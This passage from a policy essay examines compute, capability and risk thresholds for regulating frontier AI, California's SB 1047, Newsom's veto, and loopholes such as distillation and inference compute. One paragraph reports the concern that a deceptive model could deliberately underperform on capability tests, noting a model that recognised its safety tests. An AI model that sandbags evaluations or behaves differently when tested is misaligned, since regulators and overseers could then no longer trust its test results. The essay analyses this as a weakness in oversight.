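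Hooker's criticism of scaling laws is stronger. Scaling laws predict loss, but legislators need to know when a model will be able to do something dangerous. A small improvement in loss can make a big difference to a task that requires many correct steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will finish the task about 3% of the time. At 90% per step it will finish 35% of the time, and at 97% it will finish 74% of the time. Hooker reports that coding ability has followed fairly predictable curves, while some other abilities have been much more erratic. Many scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models, because each data point is expensive to produce.

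She also points out that two models can use the same compute and pose very different risks. If one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and another hasn't, a compute threshold treats the two models alike. Heim and Koessler can accept this, because testing under their scheme would reveal the difference. They say that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what compute thresholds are for, but they also cite her when they call compute a crude proxy.

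Calling compute a first filter answers Hooker's objection that a threshold catches harmless models, but not the objection that it misses dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 500 models in a year and five of them are dangerous. A threshold selects 20 models, including four of the dangerous ones. Developers have to test the 16 harmless models, and good tests then clear them. But the fifth dangerous model is below the threshold, so nobody has to test it, and improving the tests won't help. To catch that model, a regulator needs a lower threshold or some other way to bring in models that fall below it.

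Hooker's alternative is an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for the specific dangers a government cares about. Regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. She compares this with the EU's poverty-risk line, which is set at 60% of median income and so rises with incomes. A moving line would guarantee regulators some models to examine every year, so they would gain experience. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be in the top tenth, because that would depend on what its competitors released. The top tenth could also be harmless one year and leave out many dangerous models in another.

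### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold can measure compute, capability or risk. A capability threshold applies when a model has a specified ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of a harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare the three in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and find that the measures closest to what people care about are the hardest to evaluate.

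| Threshold | How well it tracks risk | How easy it is to measure | When a developer can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Loosely | Easy, with a short calculation | Before training |
| Capability | Better, though harm also depends on attackers and defenses | Hard, since testers can miss abilities | During or after training |
| Risk | Directly, if the estimate is right | Very hard, with little past data | In principle at any time, but estimates are still unreliable |

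Risk thresholds are common in older industries. American aviation officials want the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Such rules require people to state how much danger they will tolerate, which a capability threshold may not do.

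AI has no comparable history from which to estimate risk. Suppose, for example, that a government will accept at most a 0.01 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a successful biological attack, and that 50 groups would attempt one each year. A model would exceed the limit if it raised each group's chance of success by more than about two in a million. No test can detect a change that small, and if there were actually 500 groups, the permitted increase per group would be ten times smaller. Koessler and colleagues also worry that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates.

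They therefore recommend using risk and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. The risk threshold would inform the capability threshold but not fully determine it.

Capability tests have problems too. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter the result, and failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler warn that a company, or a deceptive model, could underperform on purpose. Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of its safety tests makes that worry more concrete.

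The Trump administration has nevertheless chosen a capability threshold for its voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, creates a class of "covered frontier models" defined by their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using classified tests. Participating companies would give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part and that the criteria may prove too narrow.

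A threshold like this should track danger more closely than a threshold of 10^26 operations does, at least for cyberattacks. But a company can't tell from its training plans whether its next model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials set the threshold at a sensible level. These drawbacks matter less in a voluntary scheme than they would in a law with penalties.

Some researchers have proposed a compromise called "effective compute", which scales up a developer's operation count if its methods are more efficient. If a developer's methods were twice as efficient as those of a reference model, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would count as 10^26. But efficiency is hard to measure, because the result depends on which test one uses and when. Heim and Koessler think companies can use effective compute internally but advise regulators against using it for now.

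### Compute spent after training

A developer can get better answers from a model by using more computing power for inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. The developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it, and so threatens the whole compute-threshold approach.

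A training threshold can't capture the effect of letting a model reason for longer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model reasoned for 100 times as long, it would use about 8 × 10^16. That could make a big difference to a hard problem, but it is only about two billionths of the compute used in training, so adding it to the training total would leave the model on the same side of the threshold. Counting the compute for every answer given to millions of customers would mostly measure how popular the model was.

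*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that a threshold that included inference would depend on how the model was used as well as on the model itself. A developer could release a model that was below the threshold in ordinary use, and a customer with enough chips could push it over.

The same paper notes, however, that the gains from extra inference tend to level off until researchers find ways around the plateau, so a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might gain little from 100,000 times the usual inference compute. Heim and Koessler had made a similar point about improvements after training, which they thought could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Models above the threshold can benefit from the same techniques, so the largest models should usually stay ahead.

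That answer is reassuring if the aim is to regulate only the most capable models, but not if it is to regulate every model that can help someone make a biological weapon, since such a model would still need regulating when larger ones are better. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, to leave room for later improvements. That would bring in more developers, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) already projects 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

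*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three gaps in compute thresholds: inference, distillation and fine-tuning. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce similar abilities with much less compute. Fine-tuning can change what a model does for less than 1% of the original training compute. The threshold is designed to find the developer who does the expensive training, but with these two techniques, someone else may be the one who makes a model dangerous.

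## Was SB 1047's threshold too low or too high?

After State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, some critics feared that its compute threshold would soon catch startups and universities. Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill in September, objected that it covered only the largest models and could miss dangerous small ones. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that he found the bill both not broad enough and too sweeping. Wiener complained about the same thing in a statement from his office.

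A different threshold could have satisfied critics who thought 10^26 was the wrong number, but not those who thought compute was the wrong measure. A company could also accept the threshold and object to the duties, which was largely Anthropic's position.

### What a covered developer had to do

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test the model for dangers, including any that might appear after someone modified it, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's attorney general on request.

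AGORA's fuller copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists further duties that applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm. Like the catastrophic risks that SB 53 later defined, critical harms included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight. But SB 1047 set the damage figure at $500 million, compared with $1 billion in SB 53, put no number on "mass casualties", and added other harms of comparable severity.

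From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The attorney general could sue over violations, including a failure to take reasonable care. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million, plus damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. The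 Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) points out that Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care.

The bill also covered companies that operate very large computing clusters. They would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model and be able to shut down that customer's work.

### How the definition changed

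LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. Four of them show how the definition of a covered model developed.

| Version | Models trained from scratch | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance | No separate test |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Separate from the original above 25% of its training compute |
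| Committee amendments, June 18 | The same two tests | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | The same two tests | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

The first version of SB 1047 was much broader than the last. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a model could qualify through its training compute or its expected performance on common benchmarks. A model that fell short on a particular benchmark would still count if its general capability was otherwise similar.

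The "or" mattered because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed fell to a third each year (an invented rate), then after three years a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 4 × 10^24. If the original run cost $140 million, the new one would cost about $5 million, even if chips were no cheaper. The February text would have covered that developer.

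The words "in 2024" made this worse by fixing the performance standard at that year's level. They seem to have been a mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that they were left over from an earlier draft and that Wiener had agreed to remove them.

By June 5 the performance test had been removed, and the bill covered a model only if it passed both a compute test and a $100 million cost test. Supporters had already written, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that covered models would cost over $100 million to train. But at that stage the bill also covered "other models with similar capabilities", so the figure was only a prediction about who would be covered. It became a legal condition when the bill required a model to pass both tests.

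No publicly known model met the final definition in the summer of 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, released the following month, had used more than a third. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models, and Anthropic expected to be among the companies it would apply to.

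### Would falling costs have caught startups?

The main argument that the threshold was too low was that, as training became cheaper, the bill would come to cover startups, academics and developers of open models. Fei-Fei Li, technology investors and Meta were among the opponents who feared this. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener replied that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training a large model or $10 million on fine-tuning one.

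The amended text supports Wiener's reply. Under a compute test alone, cheaper chips would let smaller companies cross the threshold. The amended bill also has a cost test, so as chips get cheaper, a developer can use more compute before the law applies.

| Market price of 10^26 operations | Cheapest covered run, compute test alone | Cheapest covered run, both tests |
|---|---|---|
| $140 million | $140 million | $140 million |
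| $50 million | $50 million | $100 million, for 2 × 10^26 operations |
| $10 million | $10 million | $100 million, for 10^27 operations |

The $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill calculated computing costs at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company couldn't have stayed under the threshold by getting a discount, and a university would have had to count donated chips at market value. Few universities could come near the threshold even with those chips included.

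Some startups could cross SB 1047's $100 million threshold, because "startup" can describe a very rich company. The Los Angeles Times (2024), for example, called Anthropic a startup in August 2024. If a company spends more than $100 million on computing power for one model, it is hard to see why being young should exempt it from a law about catastrophic risk. The more serious worry is that training budgets would grow until many companies spent that much, and the cost test would not prevent this.

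The June amendments also let the state change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, but the cost test would have largely prevented it from using this power to cover smaller developers. If 10^26 operations cost $140 million, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold to that level could cover a few more models, but lowering it further would add none, because any additional model would fail the $100 million cost test. Once the price of 10^26 operations fell to $100 million, lowering the threshold at all would have no effect. Raising it would still release developers from the law.

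Only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators might have to act if cheap models proved capable of critical harm. So the amendment that protected startups also made the threshold harder to correct if it turned out to be too high.

### Open models and fine-tuning

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, worried about being responsible for copies they no longer controlled. This was a better complaint, but it had little to do with the 10^26 threshold.

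Part of this worry was about shutdowns. The February text defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivative models on computers within "a person's" control, but did not make clear which person. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly committee, said the shutdown requirement would make it harder for developers to release open models. After later amendments, the final text required a developer to be able to stop only its own training and the models and derivatives it controlled. Li's fear that a model might be switched off while businesses were using it still applied to models that a developer runs on its own computers, but a developer can already switch those off.

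The amendments did less to address responsibility for modified copies. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If another company fine-tuned the model enough, the result became a new covered model and that company became responsible for it. Otherwise, the original developer could remain responsible.

The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was high, at about $42 million if 10^26 operations cost $140 million. The Assembly committee thought this could be a serious problem. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that a model's behavior could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee estimated those examples at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training data.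 It doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification in that range.

Raising the fine-tuning threshold would have protected more of the small companies that adapt models, but it would have left the original developers answerable for more of what other people do. Lowering it would have done the opposite, so no threshold could have suited both groups. The argument over "too low" and "too high" tends to hide this trade-off.

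Read literally, the final bill's definition of a derivative included a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would exclude nearly all the cheap modifications that worried open developers, unless the copy qualified another way, such as by being combined with other software. This may have been a drafting error, because the bill still required developers to test for the risks of modifications, including fine-tuning.

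The final bill required reasonable care, so a developer would not have been liable merely because someone misused its model. But if a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, a court might decide that a careful developer would have kept a dangerous model's weights private. Meta could reasonably have worried about such a ruling. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would only have postponed the problem until Meta trained a larger model.

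### A separate bar for danger

Some of the bill's supporters thought it set a low bar for "hazardous capability", a separate threshold based on how dangerous a model was rather than how large.

In the February version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the later duties. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. This was a demanding test to apply before the model existed. The Chamber of Commerce called a later version of the test a catch-22, because a developer would have to train the model to find out whether it was allowed to do so without the extra duties.

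The Assembly committee removed this exemption in June. The final bill no longer required developers to rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. It prohibited release only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. That is harder to establish than a dangerous capability, because a model can have one and still be safe enough to release with good safeguards.

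But removing the exemption also meant that every covered developer had to write a protocol, prepare for a shutdown and pay for audits, even if its model proved harmless. Under Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer could drop precautions after reassuring tests. SB 1047 had contained a rough version of that idea, but the committee removed it because it saw little sense in exempting some large models from a bill based on the assumption that they were all risky.

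### Anthropic's letters

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic sent the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) accepted the starting threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It said its own safety policy had been a reasonable burden for a company able to afford such a model. It mainly objected that the state could penalize a company for an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew what an adequate one looked like.

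Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would design and publish their own protocols, and the state would punish them for lying about those protocols. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used its product to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to investigate and prevent such uses.

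The legislature adopted much of this in August.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill contained |
|---|---|
| Enforcement before any harm only for dishonesty, a missing or ignored protocol, or imminent danger | Main penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible earlier |
| No Frontier Model Division, the proposed new regulator | Division removed, with some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
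| The quality of a protocol to count when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| A fine-tuning test of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| No rules on the pricing of models and computing power | Removed |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Kept |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times. In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now thought companies like itself could bear the burden, though it still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It also worried that the state's binding rules for auditors could draw audits away from the most important safety questions.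 It partly blamed the bill's proponents for the strength of the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

These letters are good evidence that a developer could object strongly to SB 1047 without thinking its threshold was in the wrong place. The only change Anthropic requested to the main threshold was a power for the state to raise it later. But the letters don't resolve the weakness of relying on liability, which is that a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. Anthropic disliked the power to seek a court order in advance, but it was one of the few parts of the bill that could have helped.

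In August 2024, Anthropic said that the protocols required by SB 1047 were flexible and that their details were up to the companies. But when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. That description fits the early versions of SB 1047 better than the final one, which listed what every protocol had to cover but left the choice of tests and safeguards largely to the developer.

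### The campaign and the votes

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Future Society also supported it. Mowshowitz read the whole text and, in *Guide to SB 1047*, called it the best "light-touch bill" supporters would ever get. The Assembly committee wrote that the requirements were "not onerous".

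The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, joined Google, Meta and OpenAI in opposing SB 1047, as did some Democrats in Congress. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the Assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the members acknowledged that the latest amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but said that substantial problems remained with the bill's "underlying construct". Another change to the threshold would not have won over critics with that view.

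The state Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The official text records that the Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate approved it the next day. It omits the vote counts, and the counts in other sources differ. An encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. The final floor debate lasted 15 minutes in the Assembly and two minutes in the Senate, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047*.

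If the Senate figure is right, votes against the bill rose from one to nine while amendments were making its duties lighter. This suggests that softening a bill late in the process may not reduce the opposition it has already attracted. It doesn't mean that the amendments backfired, because the May vote only sent the bill to the Assembly, where legislators could still change it, and by August the opposition was much better known.

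### Newsom's case against size

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, writing to the Senate that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models it covered. He asked whether the law should depend on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and computation. He did not propose a lower threshold, though his message is often read as a complaint that the threshold was too high. Lowering it to 10^25 operations would not have resolved his objection, because a small model trained on biological data could still fall below that level.

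He was right that the bill would have missed such a model. Its main duties applied only above the threshold, and unlike Biden's executive order, it had no lower threshold for models trained on biological data. It did, however, bar covered developers from punishing employees who reported that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered.

If a law misses some dangerous models, that is a reason to add to it, but not by itself a reason to reject what it covers. A legislator who shared Newsom's concern could have added a test for specialized biological models. His argument also needs the claim that covering only large models would make the public less careful about small ones. He made that claim when he warned of a false sense of security, but he gave no evidence for it. The claim isn't absurd, since officials might neglect small models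 if they believed SB 1047 had dealt with the problem. But the veto left both small and large models without new rules.

Newsom also presented size and actual risk as alternatives, but the bill used both. Compute and cost determined which developers had to assess their models, and the remaining risk determined whether they could release them.

His complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" is more persuasive. A large model that a company used only to summarize emails would have carried the same basic duties as one that helped design viruses. Since the Assembly committee had removed the exemption for models without dangerous capabilities, the developer could not avoid those duties by showing that its model was harmless. The usual defense is that a general-purpose model can later be put to other uses. That defense is strong for a publicly released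 model, but weaker for one that a company keeps to itself and uses for a single task.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz rejected Newsom's preference for rules on use, arguing that a government that allowed unsafe development and then restricted use could not enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves. That is a fair point about someone trying to build a weapon, but it overstates the problem for banks and hospitals, which regulators can inspect.

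Newsom supported some regulation in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. Safety protocols were the center of SB 1047. He said he wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, but the test records and audit reports the bill required would have supplied some of the evidence for such a study.

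When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a study of the risks and capabilities of leading models and chose Li as one of the academics to lead it. The working group he convened helped shape SB 53.

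## How fast does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

The dispute over SB 1047 was about the right threshold for 2024, but any fixed threshold goes out of date. It becomes too low because the largest training runs keep growing and chips keep getting cheaper, so each year more developers cross it, including some that legislators never meant to regulate. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, which can make the threshold too high, since a developer may be able to build a dangerous model without reaching it.

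A fixed threshold can cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different models. Raising the threshold exempts harmless large models but still misses the dangerous small ones, while lowering it catches dangerous small models but still covers the harmless large ones.

### More models above the line

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, the world's largest training run uses only a tenth as much compute as the largest run about 17 months later. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If a training run of 10^26 operations cost $140 million in 2024, and the cost of rented computing power fell in line with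 that trend, the same run would cost about $63 million in 2026 and $28 million in 2028.

A training run of 10^26 operations is no longer large for the richest companies. The biggest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the site could finish a run of that size in about two days.

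Epoch AI also keeps a list of models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU's threshold. The list runs to about mid-2025 and has 33 models, with another 22 that Epoch can't rule out. Twelve developers made the 33, and OpenAI alone made eight. The only two with estimates above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

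*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how these numbers will grow. It projects the total compute available for AI, assumes that 40% of it goes into training released models (30% from 2027), and divides that share among large and small models in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecast, with the 90% range in parentheses.

| Models released by the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
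|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar figures. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending mainly on investment, and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. The ranges in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023, but the forecast was based partly on data from those years.

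Both forecasts count models, but most of the duties fall on companies, so 81 models might mean only 20 or 30 regulated developers. Some of those models will be available only in China, where American and European rules don't apply. But the forecasts also omit models that companies never announce, and don't count modified versions separately. Even so, a regulator that prepared for seven models in 2025 should expect more than ten times as many by the end of 2028 if the law stays the same.

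### Who can tell which models are over?

Outsiders can't count these models with much confidence. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and gives no number for eight of the models. When a company publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

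Such an error can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The list puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American threshold. If that estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold. In September 2025 the same institute wrote that it expected GPT-4.5 to have taken only slightly less compute to train than xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If so, GPT-4.5 was well above the threshold.

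The problem has probably become worse since then. The benchmark method doesn't work for reasoning models, which use extra compute to think before they answer. An undated Epoch AI overview, which links to polling from July 2026, still lists Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. Either growth has slowed or companies no longer disclose enough for anyone to estimate a larger run. There may be no public estimates for closed models released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

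A developer therefore calculates its own training compute, and a journalist or competitor has little means of checking the figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, but these estimates can't show how much went into one model. This hardly matters for the five, since nobody doubts that they can pass 10^26. It matters more for a smaller company that is near the threshold and could claim to be just under it. To check such a claim, a regulator would need access to the company's records or its cloud supplier's.

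### The same ability for less compute

Suppose that in 2024 it took 10^26 operations to train a model with some dangerous ability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can get the same ability from about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026. If they become six times as efficient each year, 2.8 × 10^24 operations are enough, which is below even the EU's threshold. If chips also get cheaper, the cost would fall from $140 million to about $7 million in the first case and under $2 million in the second.

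These rates are only illustrations. Published estimates of efficiency gains vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Heim and Koessler's figure of 5 to 20 times covers improvements made after pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an older model to train a new one can reduce compute by up to about tenfold. They also estimate reductions of 20% to 76% from "model expansion", in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. They warn that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure reductions in compute.

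The widest range comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the cost of using a model with a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level chosen. Cheaper chips and price cuts contribute to that fall, so it doesn't measure how fast training is becoming more efficient. But the range shows how much the measured pace can depend on which ability is tested. Legislators care about a few particular abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon, and nobody has a good estimate for those.

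Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores, it estimated that DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, had taken 4.6 × 10^24 operations to train. The true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Part of the gap may be error in the method, but it suggests that a typical developer would have needed several times as much compute to reach the same scores. A difference that size equals more than a year of progress at the threefold rate.

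A tenfold safety margin in the threshold would last about two years if efficiency tripled annually and about 15 months if it rose sixfold.

### How GPT-5 beat a larger model

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning far more productive, especially for teaching models to reason. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

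In a rough example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training can now build an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training. At $140 million for 10^26 operations, total compute falls from about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to 1.6 × 10^25, so only the old model is above the American threshold of 10^26.

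Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI could have applied GPT-5's training methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments and more data, and it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Its total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A threshold that counts only a model's final training run leaves out most of that compute.

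In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. By the institute's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that is less than about 6 × 10^25 operations, so many of the leading models may never have reached the American threshold. Some models that did reach it were no better. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but it wasn't judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

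There is a good case that this was temporary. Developers could multiply the compute for reinforcement learning quickly because they started from so little. Epoch AI cites one estimate of tenfold growth every four months. At that pace, a stage that begins at 1% of pre-training compute matches it after eight months, and further growth then becomes as expensive as growth in pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra now leads Epoch AI's index of capabilities, according to its *Data Insights*, but outsiders can't tell whether the prediction was right without a compute figure.

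### Small models with borrowed abilities

Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because the smaller model benefits from the compute used to train its larger teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled version that falls below the threshold. The developer gains little from this if training the teacher is enough to trigger legal duties and the regulator knows the teacher exists.

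Their estimate of a roughly tenfold reduction in compute is probably too high as a general rule. It rests partly on how much smaller the new models were than their teachers, and a smaller model isn't necessarily as capable. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models with the same performance, a 2.5-fold reduction. That would still bring a model of 2 × 10^26 operations under the American threshold.

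Extra compute at the time of use can also substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount for each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains usually level off after that, although they continue for longer in mathematics and coding. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost up to $10. That would be too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it wouldn't deter someone who needed a single working cyberattack. The cost is also falling. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

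A company can also stay under the threshold by combining several smaller models in one product. A law could add up the models' compute, but they may come from several suppliers, and it isn't obvious which company would then count as the developer.

### Closing the loopholes

The simplest fix is to count every stage of training, as SB 53 does, but this doesn't help much when a small amount of later training produces a large improvement. In the GPT-5 example, counting every stage raises the total compute from $20 million to $22 million, still far below the American threshold.

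Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because scaling laws suggest that about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they thought anyone could reliably detect. The rule would spare the people who made more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, most of them with very little compute. But it would also miss some kinds of fine-tuning that, as they acknowledge in a footnote, greatly improve performance on particular tasks with 1% of the original compute or less.

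Two rules have been suggested for distilled models. A law could cover any model distilled from a teacher model above the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by ten whenever a developer uses distillation. Either rule would catch a company that hides its teacher model, but both could also catch much smaller organizations. A team of six built Orca, a model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Regulating such teams would defeat the purpose of a narrow law, unless the duties were very light.

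Legislators would also have to define distillation. A lot of new training data comes from other models, and Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train the larger model should then count toward the smaller one. If it should, every model that learned from one trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would exceed the threshold. A more practical rule might cover only companies that distill their own models. It would not cover outsiders who copy a model through its public service, but a regulator could enforce it using the developer's records.

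Inference compute is harder to account for. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference use into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations would count as 10^26 if it used 1,000 times the normal compute for each request. A developer can apply this to its own product, but it can't know in advance how long a customer will let a downloaded model run. The conversion rate also varies by task, so the rule would give up much of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

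### Moving the line

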